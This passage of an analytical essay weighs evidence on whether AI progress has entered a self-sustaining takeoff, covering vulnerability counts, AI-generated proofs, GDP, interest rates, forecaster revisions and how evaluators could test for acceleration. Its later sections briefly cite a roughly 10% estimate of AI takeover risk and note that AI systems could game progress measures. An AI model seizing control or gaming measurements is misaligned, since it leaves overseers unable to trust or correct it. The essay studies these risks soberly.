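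Developers could shorten the cycle. In Forethought's example, software becomes 30 times as efficient at training, and developers use the gain to train in a third of the time while increasing the effective size of the training run tenfold. They could also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Ord accepts that some such improvement loops take only seconds but expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model doesn't change.

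Ord warns that performance may level off on work that no program can grade, which could also limit an acceleration. AI research is partly protected from this, because a program can measure whether a new algorithm trains a model faster, but in biology AI may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could get better at making AI more efficient, at an accelerating rate, while its ability to run a business or develop a medicine improved no faster than before.

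## Signs outside the AI companies: discoveries, productivity and asset prices

A feedback loop confined to AI research could run for some time before it changed much else. Evidence from outside the AI companies is still useful, because the companies decide what to reveal about their own work. But most outside indicators respond to optimism as well as to AI. For each one, we can ask whether it could have moved because people believed in a takeoff, even if none was happening:

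| Indicator | Could belief alone move it? |
|---|---|
| Proof of a famous problem | Only by paying for more attempts |
| Speed of a program on fixed hardware | Only by paying for more work on it |
| Number of software flaws found | Yes, if money or fear leads more people to look |
| Output per hour worked | A little, through investment and spending |
| GDP | Yes, as soon as work starts on a data centre |
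| Interest rates | Yes, through what savers expect and companies borrow |
| Share prices | Yes, immediately |

Optimism about AI can lead people to fund many more attempts at a proof, but it has no effect on whether a proof is correct. The resulting discoveries are real, though they may come from a bigger search rather than better AI.

### Discoveries up to August 2026

METR's August 2026 study, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, looks for changes in the rate of discovery around January of that year. It counts public discoveries whether or not anyone credited AI, since AI can also speed up discovery by helping people. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

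Reports of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit, rose sharply:

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox, a web browser | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft's products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

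It is unclear how many of these flaws AI found. METR could link 15 of the 36 cURL flaws to AI, mostly because the person who reported them worked for an AI security company. Without those 15, cURL would still have been on course for nearly five times as many flaws as in 2025. Only 37 of the 342 Firefox reports mention AI. People may have used AI without saying so. They may also have searched harder by traditional methods because they feared attackers with AI, in which case their expectations about AI raised the count directly.

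The new flaws are not all trivial. cURL had 14 flaws above the lowest severity rating in the first half of 2026, compared with two in all of 2025. But while reported flaws rose by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the security company VulnCheck counted only 10% more flaws that attackers are known to have used. Attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw, so the gap may close.

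Mathematics probably sped up too, but this is harder to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers on the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July. But more papers don't necessarily contain more discoveries. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers in mathematical fields had no more theorems than before AI chatbots appeared. In 4,800 proofs reviewed by AI models, the error rate had, if anything, risen in 2025, although authors could have used the same models to catch many of the mistakes.

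Old lists of open problems are a better guide, because they were written before anyone knew which problems AI would solve. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100, and mathematicians solved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. Between Green's revision of the list in December 2025 and mid-August, people and AI systems solved two more and half of another. At the old pace, there would have been about an 11% chance of three or more solutions in that time, so this is only weak evidence of a change. Solutions to the much longer list of problems left by Paul Erdős also increased, but the dates of those solutions are unreliable.

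METR found no clear acceleration in optimization, the work of making programs faster or better at a fixed task. The chess program Stockfish provides the cleanest data, because testers play each version 20,000 times against the same opponent on the same machine. Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and that rate has not changed recently. Its developers have credited a language model in only one update, which made the program 0.6% faster.

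Some of the other optimization data could hardly have shown a change because they end too early. Gurobi, a commercial program for problems such as scheduling, became 13%, 9%, 13% and 1% faster in its last four yearly releases, the latest of which came out in 2025. Two contests, the NanoGPT speedrun and a similar race to train an image recognition model, did include records set with AI, but progress had not clearly sped up in either. The finding therefore rests mainly on Stockfish, these contests and a public library of solver problems, where improvements peaked around the start of 2020.

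### Why some discoveries sped up and others did not

METR suggests four explanations for the difference. People may have spent much more on looking for vulnerabilities than on other searches. AI may be better suited to some problems than to others. Companies may keep some discoveries secret. An acceleration may be harder to see where the data are poor.

Higher spending is the explanation that matters most for claims about a takeoff. If people spend ten times as much on searches and find ten times as many flaws, each dollar finds no more than before. In April, Anthropic promised up to $100 million worth of access to Mythos Preview for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. To separate the effect of better AI from that of higher spending, METR would need to know how much each search cost, including the searches that found nothing.

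Some problems also have more easy discoveries left. In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, each generation of AI quickly makes the discoveries within its reach and then gets diminishing returns. Programmers have been improving Stockfish for more than a decade, while much other software may never have been thoroughly searched for flaws. If this is the main reason for the surge in vulnerabilities found, the surge should fade until better models arrive.

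Secrecy could hide an acceleration in AI development, the field that matters most. Software makers usually announce a flaw when they fix it, but an AI company that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason to keep it private. Anthropic also limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help users develop advanced language models, which may have held back public progress. The flat optimization data are therefore weak evidence against a takeoff inside the companies, although discoveries that nobody has seen can't count as evidence for one.

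### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) explains that the conjecture makes it NP-hard to improve even slightly on the standard approximate methods for many optimization problems. Computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem. OpenAI released 377 results that month, most from a single prompt, according to a Quanta article summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

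On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which Alpöge had worked on with Claude for months, consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independently written programs had checked the proof. Investors' enthusiasm for Anthropic could not have influenced these checks.

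A single great result shows what AI can do, but it is weak evidence of how fast discoveries are coming. The Riemann hypothesis was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. At a rate of one every 26 years, the chance of a solution in any given year is about 4%. One solution in 2026 suggests that the rate has risen, but a 95% confidence interval for the new rate runs from 0.03 to 5.6 a year. That interval barely includes the old rate, and its upper end is more than 200 times its lower end.

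OpenAI's 377 results are better evidence about the rate of discovery because there are so many of them, but a company can save up discoveries and announce them together. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many problems OpenAI tried, how long the work took and what it cost.

Steady progress in AI can also produce a sudden burst of proofs. If AI's mathematical ability rises by one point a year and most problems on a list have a difficulty between 9 and 10, AI will solve almost none of them for years and then nearly all of them in one year.

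The case for an acceleration in mathematics is nevertheless much stronger than it was in August. As recently as April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that, as far as he knew, language models had not made any new discoveries. It is less clear what the proofs imply for AI research, where much of the work is harder to check.

### Growth from building AI and from using it

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to a revised government estimate that Axios reported on 25 November. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026).

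Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody uses it. If a company spends $10 billion on one, including $7 billion on imported chips, the project adds $3 billion to GDP, because GDP excludes imports. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The figure is small for such a large boom mainly because of imports. He puts the total at about 0.6% when he includes spending by people whose shares have risen in value. Expectations about AI could have produced all of this, since they lead companies to build data centres and investors to bid up shares.

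Some AI investment has also replaced other investment. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) shows that total private investment has stayed at about the same share of GDP since 2018, because the shares going to housing and other construction have fallen. Data centres compete with both for materials and possibly for money.

If businesses produce more because they use AI, the gain should appear in output per hour. Furman calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". Output per hour doubles in 33 years if it grows 2.1% a year, and would double in less than three years if it grew 30% a year, a rate some economists use as a threshold for explosive growth.

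This is good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but weak evidence against a takeoff in AI research, which could come well before AI improved other work. Companies also take years to reorganise around a new technology. A productivity boom would be hard to produce by belief alone, but it would probably come too late to be an early sign of a takeoff.

### Why explosive growth should raise interest rates

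Bond prices may show investors' expectations sooner. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that if investors expected AI to transform the economy, real interest rates (what lenders earn after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save. In both cases, borrowers compete for fewer savings and rates rise.

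The simplest version of the argument is a formula called the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = ρ + g/ε

Here ρ is people's impatience, which rises if they think they may not live to spend their savings, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and ε measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. If ρ is 1% and ε is 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, while growth of 30% gives 31%. Even a small chance of explosive growth should noticeably raise the rate. If investors thought there was a 10% chance of 30% growth next year and a 90% chance of 1%, the one-year rate would be about 4.3%.

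The evidence supports the view that real interest rates rise with expected growth. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds have tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Surveys of professional forecasters show that when expected growth rises by one percentage point, real rates rise by about half a point on average. At that ratio, a rise in expected growth from 1% to 30% would add about 15 points to real rates. But expectations have never moved that far, and changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in rates.

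The argument assumes that an extra dollar is worth less to people when they are richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues themselves describe such an exception, in which people may save as much as before to afford new AI-created products they badly want, such as treatments that extend life. Uncertainty also weakens the effect, because people who think AI might make them poorer have a reason to save more.

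### What moved rates in 2026

On 4 December 2026, ten-year US inflation-linked bonds yielded 2.90%, up from 1.85% a year earlier (Vizer, 2026, *10-Year Treasury Yield History*). With the values of ρ and ε above, a rate of 2.9% implies growth of only 1.9% a year. If investors were sure of nine ordinary years followed by one year of 30% growth, the ten-year rate would be about 4.6%. Bond investors therefore seem to think explosive growth within ten years is unlikely, though they could be wrong. Chow and colleagues, who first made this argument in January 2023, said low rates meant either that transformative AI was a long way off or that investors were badly underestimating it.

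The theory predicts a rise, but the increase of about one percentage point in a year has several other possible explanations. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that by mid-August large technology companies had sold about twice as much in bonds as in all of 2025, and that investors wanted higher returns to keep buying them. The US government was also borrowing about 6% of GDP, and markets expected the Federal Reserve to raise its own interest rate.

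Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits, rather than AI borrowing, for pushing up long-term bond yields. Yields hardly moved when AI shares fell after the November votes to restrict new data centres, and Brooks argues that they should have fallen if AI borrowing had been pushing them up. The test is reasonable but imperfect, because the elections that caused the sell-off could also have changed how much investors expected the government to borrow.

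If AI borrowing did raise rates, this would be a direct effect of companies' belief that AI will improve, which leads them to borrow to build data centres. Rates could rise this way even if savers did not expect explosive growth. The belief would also be partly self-defeating, because higher rates make data centres more expensive to finance. Robertson quotes a note by Matt King, the founder of Satori Insights, who expected real yields to keep rising "until they choke off the borrowing which has been driving them".

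*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) tries to isolate AI's effect on bond yields by examining how they changed around 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner.

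This fall in yields is the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts. In the simplest model, it would mean that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. But Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, doubt this interpretation. If faster growth would improve the government's finances, its bonds would be safer and investors would accept a lower return. Alternatively, the gains from AI may go mainly to wealthy people, who save more of their income and so push rates down.

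Estimates of the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in these estimates in the three days around each AI release and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. AI news on those days therefore can't explain the rise. But investors may have learned about AI on other days, and the data end before the increase in 2026.

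Falls this small could not hide a rise of 15 or 30 points, but they show that a small change in interest rates, up or down, is a poor guide to what investors think about AI.

### Why share prices cannot confirm a takeoff

Share prices are even harder to interpret. They depend on the profits investors expect and on the interest rate used to value those profits today, and AI could raise both, with opposite effects on the price. Suppose a share will pay $100 in ten years. At a real interest rate of 3%, it is worth $74 now. If AI doubles the payment to $200 but also raises the rate to 10%, the share is worth $77. A large change in investors' expectations of AI would then have raised the price by only 4%.

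Chow and colleagues give other reasons why share prices might not rise before a takeoff. A government might seize the profits, or they might go to a company that the public can't invest in. If AI killed everyone, the shares would be worthless. Share prices can also be high without a takeoff. A chipmaker can earn enormous profits when optimism makes the industry grow quickly, even if AI contributes nothing to its own improvement.

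Prices are still useful for measuring what people believe. Investors lose money if they are wrong, and some may know things that the public doesn't. But to test whether belief in a takeoff is accurate, we need evidence that is independent of that belief. If investors read METR's assessment of Anthropic and bid up the shares of AI companies, the higher prices reflect METR's evidence and don't add to it.

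## Observations that would separate the rival explanations

Most of the evidence so far fits more than one explanation of AI's recent progress. New evidence will be more useful if people write down beforehand what each explanation predicts. Four explanations cover most of the positions in the debate:

1. The old trend continues. Apparent accelerations come from one-off jumps or from the way people measure AI.
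2. Expectations have raised inputs. Optimistic companies and investors have paid for more chips, data and staff, which account for the faster progress.
3. AI feedback gives a limited speed-up. AI makes research faster, but the effect levels off or fades.
4. Acceleration is self-sustaining. AI feedback is strong enough to keep speeding up progress on its own.

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI does help to improve itself, but that the speed-up will be limited and won't lead to a fast takeoff. In July, two METR researchers listed several ways an acceleration could fade. For example, developers might run short of data or computing power, or AI might get better at improving algorithms but not at other work. The researchers did not find the evidence for any of these possibilities overwhelming.

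The four explanations predict different things:

| Observation | Old trend | Higher inputs | Limited AI feedback | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability slope | Unchanged, apart from jumps | Steeper while inputs grow faster than before | Steeper, then steady or flatter | Keeps getting steeper |
| Progress per unit of input | As before | As before, or lower | Rises, then levels off | Keeps rising |
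| Successive doubling times of software efficiency | About equal | Shorten only while input growth speeds up | Shorten for a while, then hold or lengthen | Each shorter than the last |
| Measured uplift | Small, or just enough to offset harder problems | Small | Clearly above 1, then levels off | Large and still rising |
| Tasks nobody trained for | Improve at the old pace | Improve faster if the money buys general skill | May lag behind AI research | May lag at first |
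| Progress after a funding cut | Slows | Loses its extra speed | Slows, but AI still helps | Keeps accelerating |

The last row covers the case where companies stop buying chips but keep running the ones they have. A spending cut deep enough to close data centres would slow progress under every explanation, because AI researchers need chips too.

Performance on tasks nobody trained for is a good check on whether a speed-up extends beyond the benchmarks. It is less useful for telling whether money or AI feedback caused the speed-up, since either could produce narrow or general improvements. Comparing successive doubling times is the best way to tell a limited speed-up from a self-sustaining one, but it takes the longest.

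### What a doubled slope adds

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change our minds. We take the probability of each explanation, multiply it by the chance that the result would occur if the explanation were true, and rescale the answers so that they add up to 100%. Suppose we learn that the capability slope has doubled, and then that compute for both training and experiments has kept growing at its old rate. All the starting probabilities and chances in this example are invented:

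| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of a doubled slope | Probability after that | Chance of unchanged compute growth as well | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 40% | 5% | 7% | 80% | 14% |
| Higher inputs | 30% | 40% | 41% | 10% | 10% |
| Limited AI feedback | 20% | 50% | 34% | 60% | 51% |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 10% | 50% | 17% | 60% | 25% |

The doubled slope is strong evidence against the old trend, but it barely distinguishes higher inputs from limited AI feedback, because a doubling is fairly likely under both. It only lowers the odds in favour of higher inputs from 3:2 to 6:5. Unchanged compute growth then shifts the odds to 5:1 in favour of limited AI feedback.

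The second result also raises the probability of the old trend from 7% to 14%, because a measurement error becomes more plausible if nobody can find extra inputs behind a doubled slope. The odds between limited and self-sustaining feedback stay at 2 to 1 throughout, because a single doubling is equally likely under both.

The answer depends on how thoroughly someone has checked the inputs. METR was confident about Anthropic's training compute but had less evidence about its compute for experiments. If we know only the training compute, higher inputs might have a 30% chance of producing the second result instead of 10%, because the company could have bought more chips for experiments. The final probabilities are then 25% for higher inputs and 42% for limited AI feedback, so the odds favor limited AI feedback by only 5 to 3.

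### Evidence that people named in advance

The forum post *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* ranks possible observations by strength. Strong evidence would include progress that kept accelerating after chip supplies approached their limits, continued large contributions from academics and Chinese companies with few chips, and methods from small experiments that also worked in large models. Companies making up for a lack of compute with talent, as Anthropic had done, would be medium evidence. Large uplift from AI coders would be weaker evidence, because once AI does all the coding, progress will probably depend on judgement about which research to pursue.

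Some of this evidence already exists. Muon, the training method from the NanoGPT speedrun, worked in the much larger Kimi K2. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than outsiders had assumed. But the supply of chips is still growing quickly, so nobody has yet seen whether progress can accelerate without that growth.

A commenter objected that a takeoff might depend on some mental ability that AI can expand but humanity can't. Studying human researchers would then reveal as little about a takeoff as the years before COVID-19 revealed about how fast it would spread. If one generation of AI failed to start a takeoff, the next still might. The writer replied that AI researchers will probably resemble a large human workforce early in a takeoff, so current returns are informative. The objection makes a takeoff harder to rule out, but the commenter accepted that a takeoff becomes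 less likely with each generation that fails to start one.

In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported on a pilot study with eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The study defined an extreme acceleration as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least as much, as a multiple, as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If effective compute grew tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow at least a millionfold in two years to meet this definition, or an average of a thousandfold a year.

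The specialists gave this a median chance of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. The groups then considered a future in which AI did better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The specialists' estimate barely moved, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating people on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research, because many expected that to happen by 2027.

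The month-long projects would therefore settle most of the disagreement between the specialists and the superforecasters about acceleration, but not about its consequences. The specialists gave a median chance above 18% to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year, while the superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5%. The gap did not close even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration. There were only 18 participants, and some disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so a few different participants could have changed the medians considerably.

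The study's definition requires three times the earlier pace for two years, so a doubled pace at Anthropic would not meet it. METR's November estimate also uses a later baseline. Even a threefold acceleration would not prove that AI was the cause, because effective compute includes chips. Both groups, however, thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then learns to do research by itself. Four named task length as a milestone and expected AI to progress from software tasks of one or two hours to research projects of more than 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra has roughly reached that length on METR's tasks, but those tasks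 are not complete research projects.

Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers may know more about the newest models, but people who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to join such companies. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to an interview, so the sample may not represent the field.

Of the 20 people who gave a clear view on whether companies will release AI that can speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep it for internal use and a fifth expected public release. If companies keep such models to themselves, public benchmarks will be least informative when a takeoff is most likely to begin.

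### How dated predictions turned out

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a takeoff during 2027, from AI that can do all of a company's coding to superintelligence. In February 2026, two of its authors scored its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). These are three of the results:

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
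|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The scenario's clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score rose 2.5 points from 72%, instead of the predicted 13. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in the scenario's underlying model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the scenario's published graph, which contained an error.

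Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75% with more data by July. The estimate depends on the method, because averaging individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75% in February. At 65% of the pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

These scores are little help in deciding which of the four explanations is right, because optimism can raise revenue and valuation, and more chips can raise test scores. The predictions that would distinguish a takeoff are about 2027.

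Greenblatt also described in advance what very fast progress would look like. He had thought METR's 50% time horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he acknowledged that this had not happened. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months after that date. The doubling time fell from 185 days in 2024 to around 135 in 2025, which was faster but far from an explosion.

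Sceptics have made larger mistakes about capability. Williams points out that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. This is a good reason to take the believers' capability forecasts seriously, but it is weaker support for their forecasts of a takeoff, which would also require AI to speed up its own development.

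### Naam, Patel and Christiano

In September 2026, Naam argued that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If a loop of strength 1 just sustains itself, today's loop is between 0.1 and 0.2. In a simple model with a loop of strength 0.2, a gain of 1 leads to a further gain of 0.2, then 0.04, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25, so AI feedback would make progress 25% faster. At a strength of 0.1, the speedup would be 11%.

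METR's later estimate suggests a stronger loop. If AI alone has raised Anthropic's pace to 1.8 times the old one, the same formula gives a strength of 0.44. The loop would then have to become a little over twice as strong to sustain itself, instead of five to ten times. This comparison is rough because the formula assumes that the effects have settled, which they probably haven't. But someone can accept METR's estimate and still think acceleration is not yet self-sustaining. The remaining disagreement is about whether the loop will keep getting stronger.

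Naam expects AI to improve extremely quickly compared with other technologies. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, that he could be underestimating it too, and that better data are needed.

Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees no sign of this. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But he argues that AI only needs to become very good at AI research, where results are easy to check, and that this research would then improve its other abilities. He expects this to produce as much progress in one year as occurred in the roughly six years between the releases of GPT-3 and GPT-6.

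Another reader, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the difficulty is in defining a measure of progress that AI can't game. Patel suggested several measures, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it solves. A more ambitious test would be to train a model only on text written before 1700 and see how long it takes to discover general relativity. These tests are harder to game than ordinary benchmarks, but a company could still train its models to play video games in general.

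Patel also cites a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Epoch AI had said that such a finding would make a software takeoff less likely. Patel thinks it doesn't necessarily do so, because the main improvements were better filtering and better synthetic data, which researchers can produce without expertise in any other field. If so, AI could do this work too. But the study used public datasets, and companies also pay specialists to write practice problems. Those specialists may be harder for AI to replace.

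Paul Christiano heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to METR's finding and to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

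Christiano's forecast of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by November 2027 is hard to refute. If none has arrived by then, the result would favour a sceptic who gave it a 1% chance over Christiano by only 0.99 to 0.67, or about 1.5 to 1. If superintelligence does arrive, the result would favour Christiano by 33 to 1. The forecast also applies only if developers don't slow down. Christiano wants them to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, and if they do, his forecast can't be tested.

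Predictions for 2027 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) allow an earlier check. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, expects superintelligence that year. Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects AI that can beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Success at these tasks, though impressive, would therefore not favour Kokotajlo's view over Erdil's. The two also disagree less than their dates suggest, since Erdil gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

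### One report and many revisions

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all its forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters named METR's report as the biggest reason they had changed their minds.

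In August, the same group had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that its forecasts had barely changed. Its previous large revision came in April, when Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). That revision also relied heavily on METR's measurements, in that case of time horizons.

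Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's report implied AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. The model may have been wrong, but such a large surprise is also a reason to suspect that METR's estimate is too high. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Their simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but several of those methods also relied on Anthropic's own data or reports from staff.

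Christiano cited METR on 16 November. The next day, Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, wrote that Christiano's interview had given him more reason to expect a transformation sooner. A reader of these revisions might conclude that several experts had independently found evidence of a takeoff, when much of their evidence came from the same report.

Double counting can greatly inflate a reader's confidence. Suppose METR's report is three times as likely if a takeoff is near as it is otherwise. A reader who starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to odds of 3 to 4, or 43%. If the reader instead treats four forecasters' revisions in response to the report as four independent pieces of evidence of the same strength, the odds become 81 to 4, or 95%.

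The revisions carry some information of their own, because Christiano had other evidence and experienced forecasters may be better than most readers at judging METR's work. But if METR's estimate turned out to be wrong, most of the revisions would lose much of their support. Mowshowitz thinks the move towards earlier dates was broadly right but worries that some people overreacted. He asks why they were so sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's graph when the companies had been describing similar progress for months.

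Agreement among forecasters can also shape what investors expect each other to do. Anthropic was about to sell shares and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). Investors might buy because they expected others to act on the forecasts for 2027, and their money could then speed up AI progress.

The same expectation could slow progress instead. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. According to Constantin, Christiano thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. A shared belief that a takeoff is close might help them agree, and a pause would then keep the forecast from coming true.

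### What a fair test needs

Anyone testing for a takeoff should fix the threshold before seeing the results, and set it so that small measurement errors can't change the conclusion. Anthropic's twofold threshold doesn't meet the second condition, because METR's estimate is too close to it. Forecasters could leave a gap instead, agreeing, for instance, that a pace below 1.3 times the old one counts against a large acceleration, that a pace above 3 times counts for it, and that anything in between leaves the question open.

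A test of self-sustaining acceleration needs at least three doublings of software efficiency, each faster than the last, while chips and staff grow no faster than before. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, the test would last about 16 months. Each doubling would be only about three weeks shorter than the last, so evaluators would have to measure the doubling times precisely.

Evaluators also need tasks that companies have not trained on. They could keep new tasks secret and use each only once, or choose video games that came out after a model finished training. This takes more work as AI improves, because harder tasks take longer to write and grade. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are already getting harder to measure.

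Outsiders need access to internal data as well. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used a chart in METR's assessment to calculate that Anthropic's internal models averaged about five AECI points ahead of its public ones between late February and late September 2026. At about 15 points a year, that is four months of progress that the public could not see. Brinton suggests allowing companies to use only publicly released models for their own research. This would remove most of the delay, but outsiders would still not know how many chips and researchers went into each improvement.

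Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. For a takeoff, such a claim would have to include the company's compute for training and experiments, its research staff and its gains in software efficiency. An outside evaluator would check the figures and publish whether the company had crossed an agreed threshold, even if the figures stayed secret. Evaluators should start keeping these records while money is still plentiful, so that if funding falls, they can compare progress before and after the cut.
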